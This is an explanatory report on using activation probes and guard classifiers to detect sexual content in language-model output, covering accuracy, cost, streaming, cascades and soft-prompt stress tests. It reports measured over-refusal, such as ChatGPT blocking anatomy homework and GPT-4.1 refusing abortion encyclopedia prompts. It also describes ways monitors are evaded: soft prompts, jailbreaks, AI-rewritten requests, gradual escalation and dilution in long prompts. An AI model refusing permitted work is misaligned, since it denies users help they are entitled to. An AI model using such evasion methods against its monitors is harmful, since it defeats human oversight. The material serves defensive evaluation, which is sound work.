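F1 combines recall and precision, so frequent false alarms lower it even when recall is high. A detector with 90% recall and 50% precision, for example, has an F1 of 64%. Jiao and colleagues calculated F1 separately for harmful and safe texts and averaged the two. Over seven datasets of general harmful content, SIREN on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 86.3%, against 77.0% for Llama Guard 3. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, SIREN averaged 86.7%, against 83.4% for Qwen3Guard, though Qwen3Guard did better on two of the seven datasets.

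The team trained SIREN on examples from all seven datasets, so part of its lead may come from learning what each dataset's annotators counted as harmful. A fairer test used a dataset that SIREN had not seen, in which annotators had marked harmful passages in the reasoning that models write before they answer. SIREN on the 8B model still beat Llama Guard by an average of 11.2 points. None of these scores measures detection of sexual content alone, because the team reduced the labels in every dataset to harmful and safe. The team did this even to OpenAI's moderation data, which originally had separate sexual categories.

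The same probe design can score very differently on different datasets. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but 83% and 84% on two broader sets of harmful text. These probes classified text only as harmful or safe. The 99% probably reflects how easy it is to tell WildJailbreak's two classes apart, and is weak evidence of how well the probes would work on erotica and romance.

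In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) tested how well a single direction in a single layer separates safe from unsafe prompts. They chose the layer where a simple linear method separated the two best, then fitted a linear probe there with 500 examples. On Llama-3.2-3B, the probe's F1 was 0.99 for prompts about finance and 0.98 for law, but 0.80 to 0.83 for social media. It was 0.75 on ToxiGen, a set of about 250,000 machine-written texts in which the hate speech is mostly implicit. None of the test categories covers sexual content specifically.

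The ToxiGen result is probably the most relevant to sexual text, because innuendo and euphemism are implicit too. Raising the number of training examples per class from 250 to 5,000 only moved the F1 on Llama-3.2-3B from about 0.76 to 0.77, so the limit seems to be the single direction, or the model's activations at that layer, rather than a shortage of labels. SIREN gained about eight points by combining layers, though on other data.

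The probe still beat every guard model in the study, including Llama Guard 3, whose 1B version had an F1 of 0.67 on ToxiGen. But Ermellino and colleagues trained a new probe for each domain on that domain's own labels, while the guard models applied their developers' policies, so the gap partly reflects that difference. An operator can fit a probe to a new policy with a few hundred examples, which is a practical benefit for sexual content because policies vary so much between services.

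The same model's probes also varied in performance by language. With 200 training examples per language, their F1 on general safety prompts was 0.84 in German, 0.76 in Russian and 0.75 in Arabic. A company that measured errors only in English could badly misjudge how often its probes fail in other languages.

The team also claims that the direction is causal, meaning that the model relies on it, but the evidence is weak. They subtracted the probe's direction from the activations of unsafe prompts and gave the altered activations back to the same probe, which labelled them safe. This follows almost directly from how a linear probe works. The team did not check whether the change affected what the model wrote.

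### What monitoring costs

Running a separate language model over all traffic is expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that screening text for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25% to the computing cost. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how much of that cost Anthropic could save by reusing activations the main model already computes (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

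The detectors' training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, of which 2,500 came from red-teamers who had obtained a harmful answer from a model. Many of the harmless test prompts sounded dangerous. The study covered no sexual content, and the detectors classified only prompts.

One of the probes scored each token and kept a running average, in which every new token counts for half:

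average at token t = 0.5 × score at t + 0.5 × average at t − 1

The verdict depends on the highest value that the average reaches. Another probe used a question that the system appended to the prompt, much like the prompted probes OpenAI's researchers tested. A third method retrained a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier and left the original in place.

| Monitor | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Cost of a separate classifier that performs about as well |
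|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean of all tokens | 0.1% | Less than 0.6% |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between 2% and 9% |
| Probe with an appended question | 3% | Between 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About 25% |

A probe with a running average uses almost no compute and performs about as well as a small dedicated classifier, while a single retrained layer performs about as well as a large one. Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models secret, so the compute figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that use the least compute are illustrative, but the broad pattern does not depend on the exact values. The comparison gave extra weight to low false-positive rates, between 0.1% and 10%, where a monitor on a large service has to operate.

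Cunningham and colleagues warn that none of the attacks was adaptive. The red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about these detectors, which ran on an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Probes may do relatively worse against attackers who target them directly, partly because they sit inside the model under attack. The figures are a reasonable guide to how much compute the probes need and how well they perform on traffic where nobody is trying to evade them.

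Probes also did well on speed in other comparisons. Sentinel added about 50 milliseconds per prompt, even on a model with 72 billion parameters. On the 250,000 ToxiGen texts, the single-direction probe on Llama-3.2-3B took about 16 minutes, including the time spent choosing a layer, while the 8B Llama Guard took 3 hours and 43 minutes. A probe on the model that is already writing the text would save more time.

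### One million completions

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 completions, of which 0.1% are explicit. A probe with 90% recall catches 900 of the 1,000 explicit completions. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 permitted ones. Only about 8% of the completions it flags are explicit, even though both rates sound good.

The general formula for precision, where π is the share of explicit completions, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, is

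precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The share π affects precision as much as the quality of the probe does. At the 1.49% share in OpenAI's random samples, 58% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. Most test sets contain far more harmful text than ordinary traffic does, so an operator cannot assume that a probe will be as precise in a service as it was on a test set. Lower recall also reduces precision. If the probe caught only 25% of explicit completions at a 1% false-positive rate, as Sentinel did with toxic text on its hardest test set, it would raise 250 correct alarms and the same 9,990 false ones.

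A second, stronger classifier can check the flagged completions. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones.

| | Explicit | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| All completions | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 900 | 9,990 |
| Still flagged after the second classifier | 855 | About 500 |

Precision rises from 8% to 63%, and the second classifier has to process only 10,890 completions, or 1.1% of the traffic. If it costs a quarter as much to run as the main model and the probe costs 0.1%, the whole system adds

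0.1% + 1.1% × 25% ≈ 0.4%

to the computing bill, compared with 25% for running the second classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues found savings of a similar kind on their weapons prompts. With either the running-average probe or the retrained layer as a first stage, they cut the cost of their largest classifier by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance.

The probe misses 100 explicit completions and the second classifier wrongly clears another 45, for a total of 145. Lowering the probe's threshold would recover some of the 100. If the lower threshold gave 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the second classifier would have to process about 5% of the traffic. The system would then catch 76 more explicit completions and wrongly block about 2,000 more permitted ones. That tradeoff is probably not worthwhile for adult erotica on a service that merely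 prefers to avoid it, but many operators would accept far more wrong blocks per additional catch for text that sexualises children.

The example also assumes that the second classifier can clear 95% of the probe's false alarms. Those alarms are the love scenes, medical leaflets and survivors' accounts that look most like explicit text, so they may confuse the second classifier too. If it cleared only 70% of them, about 3,000 wrongful blocks would remain and precision would drop to 22%. A probe therefore works best with a classifier that makes different mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, two stages sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, which the team attributes to the stages making different errors. An attacker can exploit this arrangement, because text that gets past the weak first stage never reaches the strong second one.

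### Judging unfinished text

Chat services usually display a completion while the model is still writing it, so a detector has to judge incomplete text. SIREN can do this without further training. After each token, it averages the activations so far and computes a new score. Jiao and colleagues compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard built for this purpose, on reasoning in which annotators had marked the harmful passages. SIREN caught more of the harmful texts at the end of the marked passage and at every point up to 256 tokens after it.

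This test included only harmful texts, so it gives no false-positive rate. That is a serious gap, because false positives on single tokens add up over a long text. *NExT-Guard* (2026) evaluates several streaming guards by counting a text as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) ends the completion only after it has counted a minimum number of harmful tokens. A higher minimum prevents more false alarms but lets the user see more of an explicit passage.

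According to *FreoStream* (2026), guards that judge each token without knowing what follows often block sensitive but harmless content. Jiao and colleagues propose a threshold that starts out lenient, when a model may only be repeating a sensitive question, and gets stricter as the model moves towards its answer. They did not test how well this works. For fiction, an operator could use the same idea to give a scene time to develop.

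An operator can also hold back the most recent text. If the model writes 50 tokens per second and the service displays them 25 tokens late, the user waits an extra half-second, and the monitor can use that time to flag the text before it appears. That is enough for a probe, which produces its score as the model computes each token, whereas a separate classifier lags by at least one pass through its own network. But a short buffer would not cover the longest delays in the SIREN test. At that speed, an alarm 256 tokens after the end of the passage comes about five seconds late, and the user may have read the whole passage by then.

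Services can remove text from the screen, but users may already have read or copied it. A company that sends tokens to another firm's application can't recall them at all. For categories where any exposure is unacceptable, the safest choice is to withhold the whole completion until the check is finished. A 500-token answer would then appear after ten seconds instead of immediately.

### Stopping, trying again, escalating and refusing

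When the probe fires, the simplest response is to stop the model. This takes no further computation, and the user sees only the text the service has already displayed. But if the alarm is false, the user gets an incomplete answer. At the rates in the example above, more than nine in ten interruptions would be mistakes if the probe acted alone.

The service can instead discard the completion and have the model write another. This suits unrequested sexual themes like those in AI Dungeon, because a second attempt may well avoid them. A false alarm does little harm, since the user only waits a little longer and gets a slightly different text.

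Regeneration works badly when the user wants explicit text and the model will write it, because every new attempt gives the probe another chance to miss. A probe with 90% recall misses 10% of explicit completions. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one explicit completion gets through rises to 19% with one retry (1 − 0.9²) and 41% with four (1 − 0.9⁵). Real misses are probably not independent, since the same prompt tends to produce similar text, but retries still make a miss more likely. A service that regenerates should allow only one or two retries and then refuse. It should also count a user's clicks on a "try again" button toward that limit, since they have the same effect.

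Passing a completion to a larger classifier makes the most sense when the probe's score is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a first stage could sort texts into clearly harmless, clearly harmful and uncertain, and send on only the uncertain ones. During generation, the service can pause the display while the larger classifier runs. Based on the figures above, about 1% of users would notice a pause. The larger classifier could also receive the parts of the conversation that establish age and consent, which a probe with a short window might miss.

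Refusal is most natural when the probe fires before the model has written anything, because no text has to be removed from the screen and the model can explain what it will not write and offer something else. If the probe fires mid-completion, the service can replace the text with a fixed message or ask the model to continue differently. It can also steer the activations away from sexual content and let the model carry on, but the model must then produce acceptable text from an altered state.

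The right response can depend on how severe the content is as well as on the detector's confidence. *BingoGuard* (2025) defines four levels of risk for sexual content. Educational resources about sexual wellness are at the lowest level, non-graphic mentions of sexual acts at the second, and graphic descriptions of extreme acts at the highest. A service could show text at the lowest level, send the middle levels to a second classifier and block the highest immediately. Text that sexualises a child would still need its own rule, even if the wording is mild.

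### Health, education and fiction

An average false-positive rate doesn't show which texts are wrongly flagged. Suppose health, education and romance make up 5% of the permitted completions in the example, or 49,950 texts, but account for 80% of the probe's 9,990 false alarms. The probe then wrongly flags 16% of those texts and only 0.2% of everything else. If every alarm blocked the text, someone writing a permitted romance over ten completions would have an 83% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.84¹⁰), assuming independent errors. Most other users would never see one, so the overall rate and the number of complaints could both look acceptable.

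There seem to be no published measurements of how often a probe wrongly blocks sexual health advice or romance. The available evidence concerns whole products and models, whose refusals come from their training as well as from any filters. It suggests that harmless text does get blocked and that keywords contribute to this. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) found that ChatGPT blocked harmless educational prompts, including anatomy homework, most often when the prompt contained words associated with a forbidden category. In the same tests, ChatGPT let through a small amount of borderline sexualised content that avoided explicit terms.

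Over-blocking can appear suddenly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals over time and recorded a jump for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on prompts about abortion, although OpenAI had announced no change of policy. When the researchers ran a prompt for an encyclopedia page on abortion 100 times, the model refused openly 88 times and less explicitly the other 12. It also refused a prompt about anti-abortion movements in 75 of 100 runs, although it had not refused that prompt before. A tester who ran the second prompt only once could easily have missed the refusals, so tests for over-blocking need repeated runs and need to continue after launch.

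*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) tested six leading models on 400 books. People had tried to have half of these books removed from American libraries or schools, including *Lolita* and Judy Blume's *Forever*. Across 40,800 tests, the models declined to discuss these restricted titles in only 0.07% of cases. They added cautionary language to restricted books more often than to the others, by 8 to 15 percentage points, mainly because of sexual content. Discussing a novel is a much easier case than writing a love scene, so the low refusal rate is weak evidence about how models handle fiction they write themselves. But the results do show that a model can handle a sexual theme without blocking the conversation, and a warning inconveniences the reader far less than a refusal.

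An operator who wants to limit wrongful blocks has to measure them separately for each kind of permitted text, on large enough samples. If a probe blocks none of 300 health leaflets, its true false-positive rate on leaflets could still be 1%, because a probe with that rate would block none of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The texts should also be the model's own answers to real questions, since a polished leaflet may be easier to recognise as permitted than a frank reply to a worried teenager.

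## What is a soft prompt, and what does it test?

A soft prompt is a few input vectors that a program adjusts step by step until the model writes a chosen kind of text. The vectors enter the model where word vectors do, but they need not correspond to any words. Developers can use a soft prompt to test how a probe performs when somebody is trying to get explicit text past it, because error rates on ordinary traffic are a poor guide to this.

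The technique began as a way to adapt a model to new tasks without changing its weights. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) showed that one model could serve many tasks if the operator stored a small set of vectors for each. On eight language-understanding tasks, this "prompt tuning" with 100 vectors, or about 410,000 numbers, matched retraining all 11 billion weights. The largest model did well even with a single vector.

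### The objective

Suppose a tester has N prompts x₁ to x_N, and a target completion yᵢ for each. The tester places k vectors, together called P, before every prompt and looks for the P that minimises

L(P) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(yᵢ,ₜ | P, xᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Here yᵢ,ₜ is token t of target i, and p is the probability that the model gives this token after the soft prompt, the prompt and the earlier tokens of the target. The loss falls as the targets become more likely. If there is one target, with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the loss is −log(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2), or about 4.6. If a change to P raises the second probability to 0.4, the loss falls to about 3.2.

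The program runs the model, computes the loss, and works backwards through the layers to find how the loss depends on each number in P. It then moves P a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

P ← P − η ∇L(P)

where ∇L(P) is the gradient and η a small step size. Lester and colleagues repeated this for 30,000 steps. The model's weights stay frozen throughout, but computing the gradient requires white-box access to them.

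To test a safeguard against sexual text, the tester uses explicit completions as the targets. The test is mostly limited to adult fiction because the law restricts material involving minors.

### How much freedom five vectors give

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so five tokens carry about 85 bits. Five vectors of 4,096 numbers contain 20,480 free values, or about 328,000 bits at 16 bits per value.

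A model cannot use all that precision. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single vector can carry in practice. They optimised one vector until Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the opening of a book exactly, then lengthened the passage one token at a time until the optimisation failed. The passage reached 1,438 tokens on average. The model could predict much of this text without the vector, so the vector had to supply only about 4,400 bits, or three per token. That is 7% of the vector's nominal capacity, but about 50 times the information in five ordinary tokens.

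Capacity also grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, according to *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025). If so, five vectors could carry about 22,000 bits, as much information as 1,300 freely chosen tokens.

### Why defenders use such a severe test

The program can choose the vectors for real words, among others. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) therefore notes that tuning input vectors gives an upper bound on what a search over words can achieve. If no soft prompt of five vectors could defeat a safeguard, no text of five tokens in the same place could either. But the bound applies to the best possible soft prompt, which the program may not find.

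Vectors are also much faster to search. A program can adjust a vector in small steps along the gradient, but it can only swap one word for another, which may change the output abruptly. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that deciding whether a word prompt of limited length can reach a given loss is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

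In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) estimated that an established word-based attack took about 128 times as much computation per example as their attack on vectors. Their attack slightly changed the vectors of words already in the prompt, while a soft prompt adds new vectors. Both can be optimized by following the gradient. They also found that models trained to resist the vector attack became substantially more resistant to several text attacks. This result suggests that vector and text attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses, though the study used general harmful requests and models with at most seven billion parameters.

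### When the defence fails

A soft prompt defeats the defence only when it makes the model write explicit text that the probe does not flag. The attack fails if the probe flags the erotica, or if the unflagged text is harmless, such as a recipe.

Suppose a tester puts a soft prompt before 200 new prompts. The model writes 120 explicit completions, and the probe flags 102 of them. It misses the other 18, so the attack success rate is 9% (18 of 200) and the probe's recall under attack is 85% (102 of 120). A tester should report both, because the attack success rate can also fall when the model refuses more often, even if the probe is no better.

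The tester has to fix the probe's threshold before the attack, because a probe that flags everything would pass.

A probe might also react to the soft prompt's unusual input vectors rather than to the sexual text. To check this, the tester can optimise other soft prompts to produce permitted text, such as recipes and non-explicit love scenes, and count how often the probe flags it. If the probe flags most of these completions too, its high recall in the main test is not evidence that it recognises sexual content under attack.

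### The size of a soft prompt as a measure of distance

A soft prompt can also test the model without any probe. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses the number of vectors needed to produce a behaviour as a measure of how accessible that behaviour is. For a model M, a set of examples D and a loss threshold T, the conditional distance is

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

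where L(M, D, n) is the loss with an optimised soft prompt of n vectors. A behaviour that needs one vector is close to what the model already does, while one that needs hundreds is distant. The tasks in the study had no obvious threshold, so Nordby instead looked for the point at which more vectors stopped reducing the loss by a meaningful amount.

Nordby ran most of the experiments on small open models with 70 to 410 million parameters, using a single consumer graphics card, and measured the loss on examples not used in training. For pathfinding and chess, a small network generated the vectors from conditions such as the players' ratings. The table gives the loss for some of the tasks.

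| Task | Model parameters | No soft prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token | 410 million | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Find a path on a grid | 410 million | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 410 million | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Predict chess moves | 160 million | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
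| Predict ordinary text | 410 million | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Four vectors were enough to make the model repeat one token almost perfectly. Chess performance kept improving up to 1,024 vectors, where the loss was 0.91, but the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Soft prompts did not improve the prediction of ordinary text. This is expected because the model's original training had already optimised it for that task.

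In the experiment closest to testing a safeguard, Nordby tried to use a soft prompt to undo the chat training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Without soft prompts, the chat version's loss on ordinary text was 0.0245 higher than the original version's. With a soft prompt of 64 vectors for each version, the gap shrank to 0.0087. The chat version still tended to write dialogue, but in sample conversations it was more likely to behave badly as the assistant. Nordby takes this as support for the view that fine-tuning is often shallow. The evidence is fairly weak, since the initial gap was tiny and there were few samples.

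None of the tasks involved sexual text. A developer could apply the same measure to erotica before and after training a model to refuse it. If one vector was enough both times, the training would have made erotica harder to elicit with ordinary prompts but left it about as easy to elicit with a soft prompt.

The measured distance depends on the optimiser as well as the model. Most of Nordby's runs ended before converging, and in pathfinding 64 vectors did worse than 16, although a longer prompt should be able to do at least as well. A better search might reach the same loss with fewer vectors, so each measured distance is best treated as an upper limit. The number of vectors is also a coarse unit, since a single vector can carry thousands of bits.

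### Attacking and retraining a probe

Developers can use soft prompts to improve a probe as well as to test it. An attack-and-retrain loop has four steps:

1. Train a probe on labelled completions.
2. Search for soft prompts that defeat this probe and all the earlier ones.
3. Add the new attacks to the training set, together with all those from previous rounds.
4. Train a new probe on the whole set and return to step 2.

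Keeping the old attacks in the training data matters because a probe trained only on the latest ones could stop catching those from the first round. The final test needs attacks that were not used in the loop.

One version of the loop, designed for harmful output in general, allows soft prompts in at most five places in the input. This keeps the attack closer to what a user might achieve with text. An attack that could insert vectors anywhere would be stronger, but a probe trained against it might learn to handle inputs that never occur. There seem to be no published results for the five-place version, so its effect on recall and false positives is unknown.

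Training on unrealistic attacks is also a risk when developers train the model itself to resist changes to its internal states. According to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*, training on artificial states can make a model refuse too much. The funded project, which runs from March 2026 to July 2027, aims to restrict such attacks to states that real inputs could produce. A probe trained on unrealistic soft prompts could also become too cautious and flag more romance or health advice, so a developer should measure false positives on these texts again after every round of training.

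### Could a user do the same with words?

The loop's designer assumes that some text of about 1,000 tokens would affect the model in much the same way as a soft prompt of five vectors. This is plausible because the two hold similar amounts of information, about 17,000 bits for the tokens and perhaps 22,000 for the vectors, but that doesn't guarantee that any text can have the same effect.

Yu and colleagues give theoretical reasons to doubt that every soft prompt has a matching text. They prove that for some sets of questions, no fixed model can produce every possible set of answers, to within a given loss, through word prompts of practical length. Other researchers had shown that soft prompts can achieve this kind of memorisation in suitable models. Yu and colleagues also found that when a word prompt is much longer than the task, the model is likely to give the same answer to all questions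 of equal length that end in the same token. A long text might therefore stop the request from affecting the answer, while a five-vector prompt would not. These theorems cover worst cases and idealised tasks, so they do not rule out a matching text for any particular soft prompt.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a vector to a model's activations almost surely produces a state that no text prompt can produce. There are only countably many texts, while activations vary continuously, so nearly all possible states correspond to no text. The same reasoning probably applies to soft prompts. But the theorem covers only exact matches, and a text could defeat a probe without exactly reproducing the soft prompt's activations. The paper leaves approximate matches to future work and recommends that researchers report failures under white-box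 access separately from failures under text prompts.

Users of a hosted model cannot submit vectors, because the service accepts only text and converts it into vectors itself. Nordby regards this as an advantage, since developers and authorised testers can use soft prompts without giving ordinary users a practical attack. People who download a model's weights can optimise soft prompts, but they can also run the model without the probe. A soft prompt is therefore mainly a stress test for a probe. It is a more realistic threat when a developer has tried to remove sexual content from a published model's weights, because the user cannot simply leave that defence out.

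A successful soft prompt also does little to help testers find text that works. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports that the nearest words to an optimised prompt often seem irrelevant to its task. Asking the model does not help much either, since *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* found that a model given a standard soft prompt could not describe the prompt's instructions. Testers who want to know whether users can defeat a probe still have to attack it with text.

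### Finding a behaviour or supplying it

A soft prompt may supply the forbidden text instead of revealing that the model can write it. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with random strings of letters, digits and symbols. A single vector could make a model produce 150 random characters, and ten vectors could make it produce more than 400. With 94 possible characters, a random string of 150 contains about 980 bits. The model could not have learned the string in training, so essentially all of that information must have come from the vector.

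Chen and colleagues also tested models that developers had tried to make forget facts about fictional writers. The writers were invented for the test, so an ordinary model could not have known these facts. The researchers measured how many vectors it took to make Llama 2 give each answer. A model trained on the facts needed 2.95 on average, one that had never seen them needed 3.07, and seven versions that had supposedly forgotten them needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. The attack worked equally well whether or not the model knew the answer, so its success could not show that any knowledge remained.

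The same problem would arise if a tester optimised one soft prompt for one erotic passage. The vectors could contain much or all of the passage, and the model would only have to decode them. A single vector can hold more than 1,000 tokens of ordinary prose, which is enough for most scenes. A short conditional distance to such a fixed target would therefore not be evidence that the model was already prone to the behaviour.

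This is less of a danger when the soft prompt has to work across many prompts. Suppose the training set has 1,000 explicit completions of 300 tokens each. At three bits per token, they contain about 900,000 bits, far more than the 22,000 or so that five vectors might carry. If the model then responds to held-out prompts with new explicit scenes that have different characters and plots, most of the content must come from the model. The held-out prompts should also come from different stories, for the same reason that a probe's training and test sets should not share a novel.

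A soft prompt seems able to give a model only some new skills. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tested a predictor trained on tosses of coins with random biases. Soft prompts improved its predictions on new tasks, but could not adapt it optimally to a mixture of two particular coins. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) constructed sets of examples that a single layer with fixed weights cannot memorise with a soft prompt of any length. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) summarises the theory as requiring that a new task not differ too much from those in the model's original training. The ability to write varied, fluent erotica is therefore more likely to come from the model than from a soft prompt of five vectors, but a particular passage could come from either.

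A tester can check whether the soft prompt is supplying the behaviour by running the same search on a model trained on little or no erotica, such as one trained on children's stories. If the soft prompt works equally well there, it is probably supplying the behaviour.

### When the search finds nothing

A defence may survive a soft-prompt search only because the search was poor. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with random strings, some starting points failed, and they had to restart the search with a different random seed, up to ten times for a single string. If they had stopped after the first failure, they would have wrongly concluded that the model could not produce that string. Allowing more steps also helped. When they raised the limit from 3,000 to 10,000 steps in their tests on the fictional writers, every answer needed only one or two vectors.

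Searching from several random starts shows how strong the defence is much better than searching from one. If each start has a 30% chance of finding a failure, one search misses it 70% of the time, but ten independent searches all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Starts from the vectors of real words are also worth including, since Lester and colleagues found that these worked better than random numbers in smaller models. The tester should report the result of every start, because an average can hide one that succeeded.

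The search budget has to be the same for every defence in a comparison, and the tester should fix it in advance. It covers the number of vectors, where they go, and the number of steps and starts. Otherwise, a developer might search for a week against a rival's probe and for only an hour against their own. A tester could use five vectors, 10,000 steps and 20 starts against each probe, then repeat the test with a larger budget to see whether the ranking holds. Even then, the result applies only to this kind of gradient-based search. Some defences make gradients uninformative without removing the weakness, so testers also need attacks that do not rely on gradients.

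### Judging the output

A low loss does not mean that the model will write the target text. During optimisation the model receives the correct earlier tokens at every step, but in use it has to continue from its own output. Tarasov and colleagues tested this with fixed passages of 1,568 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. The model predicted 99.96% of the tokens correctly when it received the correct earlier ones, but only 40% on average when it generated the passage itself. An error at the first or second token was often enough to make the rest diverge from the passage.

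A tester can also make the opposite mistake, because a soft prompt that fails to reproduce its target may still lead the model to write a different explicit scene. The tester therefore has to let the model generate complete texts and judge those instead of relying on the loss.

The judge should be a person, or a classifier that played no part in training the probe or optimising the soft prompt. If the same classifier labelled the probe's training data, it and the probe probably miss some of the same sexual text. When both miss a euphemistic scene, the test would count it as permitted text and record no failure. Human judges should not know whether the probe fired, since that could influence borderline decisions.

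Judges also need to record whether the text is coherent. When Tarasov and colleagues put one of their optimised vectors before ordinary questions, the models lost almost all ability to write correct answers. A soft prompt for erotica could similarly leave the model producing a jumble of sexual words. A strict policy might still forbid that output, but a probe that misses it may not have missed anything a user would want to read.

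## Do the probes hold up under sustained red-teaming?

In 2021 and 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a text filter that would almost never fail, even when people deliberately attacked it. A story generator took three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and a classifier rejected the new sentence if it described an injury to any character. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* that they chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training. Erotica has the same advantage as a test case. Their classifier was a small language model retrained on labelled text, so the results are not direct evidence about probes. But the team measured robustness by how long a person needed to find a failure, and that measure can be used for any detector.

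The team trained the first version of the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story snippets. Three rounds of attack and retraining followed. Contractors wrote injurious sentences that the classifier accepted, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors then produced more with editing software. The team added about 19,000 of these examples to the training set. The table gives the average time contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

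| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the editing software | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the editing software | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

This improvement did not show up in tests on ordinary text. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of these, so recall was about 99.9% before and after the retraining. Yet a contractor could typically defeat either version in under an hour.

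The team got this recall with a strict threshold that rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers hardly noticed, because the generator tried again after each rejection, and judges rated the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. But a chat service that refused a quarter of permitted love scenes would get many complaints. Defeating the final filter would also probably take longer than the contractors' attacks did, because their interface accepted an attack once the classifier's score fell below 5%, whereas the final threshold was about 0.2%.

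How long it takes to find a failure also depends on who is attacking. The contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implied an earlier death. The researchers found more blatant failures with the same software. A developer who hires inexperienced testers could easily overestimate a detector's robustness.

### Long prompts, long chats and rewritten requests

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes used activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classified only the user's input. The team trained most of them without very long prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code with a harmful request added. Other tests included known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and conversations that became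 malicious over several turns.

The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to classify each input. The first probe averages its score over all tokens, and the second is an attention probe. The third applies attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window score. The fourth takes the highest value of a running average.

| Test | Mean | Attention | Attention in windows | Running average | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
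|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 5.4% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| Missed: requests rewritten by an AI | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Wrongly flagged: ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 13.6% | 0.7% |
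| Wrongly flagged: harmless security chats | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 75.4% | 19.7% |

The first two probes failed on long prompts even when nobody was trying to fool them, because the harmless text diluted the request. A very long role-play would dilute a single explicit scene in the same way. A window of ten tokens avoids this. The attention probe also worked when trained on long prompts, missing 1.3% of attacks, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

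Conversations that escalate gradually were harder to detect. The windowed attention probe, which the team selected for further experiments, missed about a quarter of them. The running average caught nearly all of them but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The percentages imply that there were only about 61 of these conversations, so small differences in their results mean little. Gradual escalation matters for sexual text because many role-plays begin innocently, and a probe that reacts to any sign of escalation would probably block a lot of permitted romance.

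For the adaptive test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request, and the team checked that the rewritten request still led to a harmful response. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten requests, about five times its miss rate on the plain ones. Gemini rewrote each request only once, with no feedback on whether it had evaded the probe. A more elaborate method that revised failed attempts did not do significantly better, though a determined attacker using other methods might.

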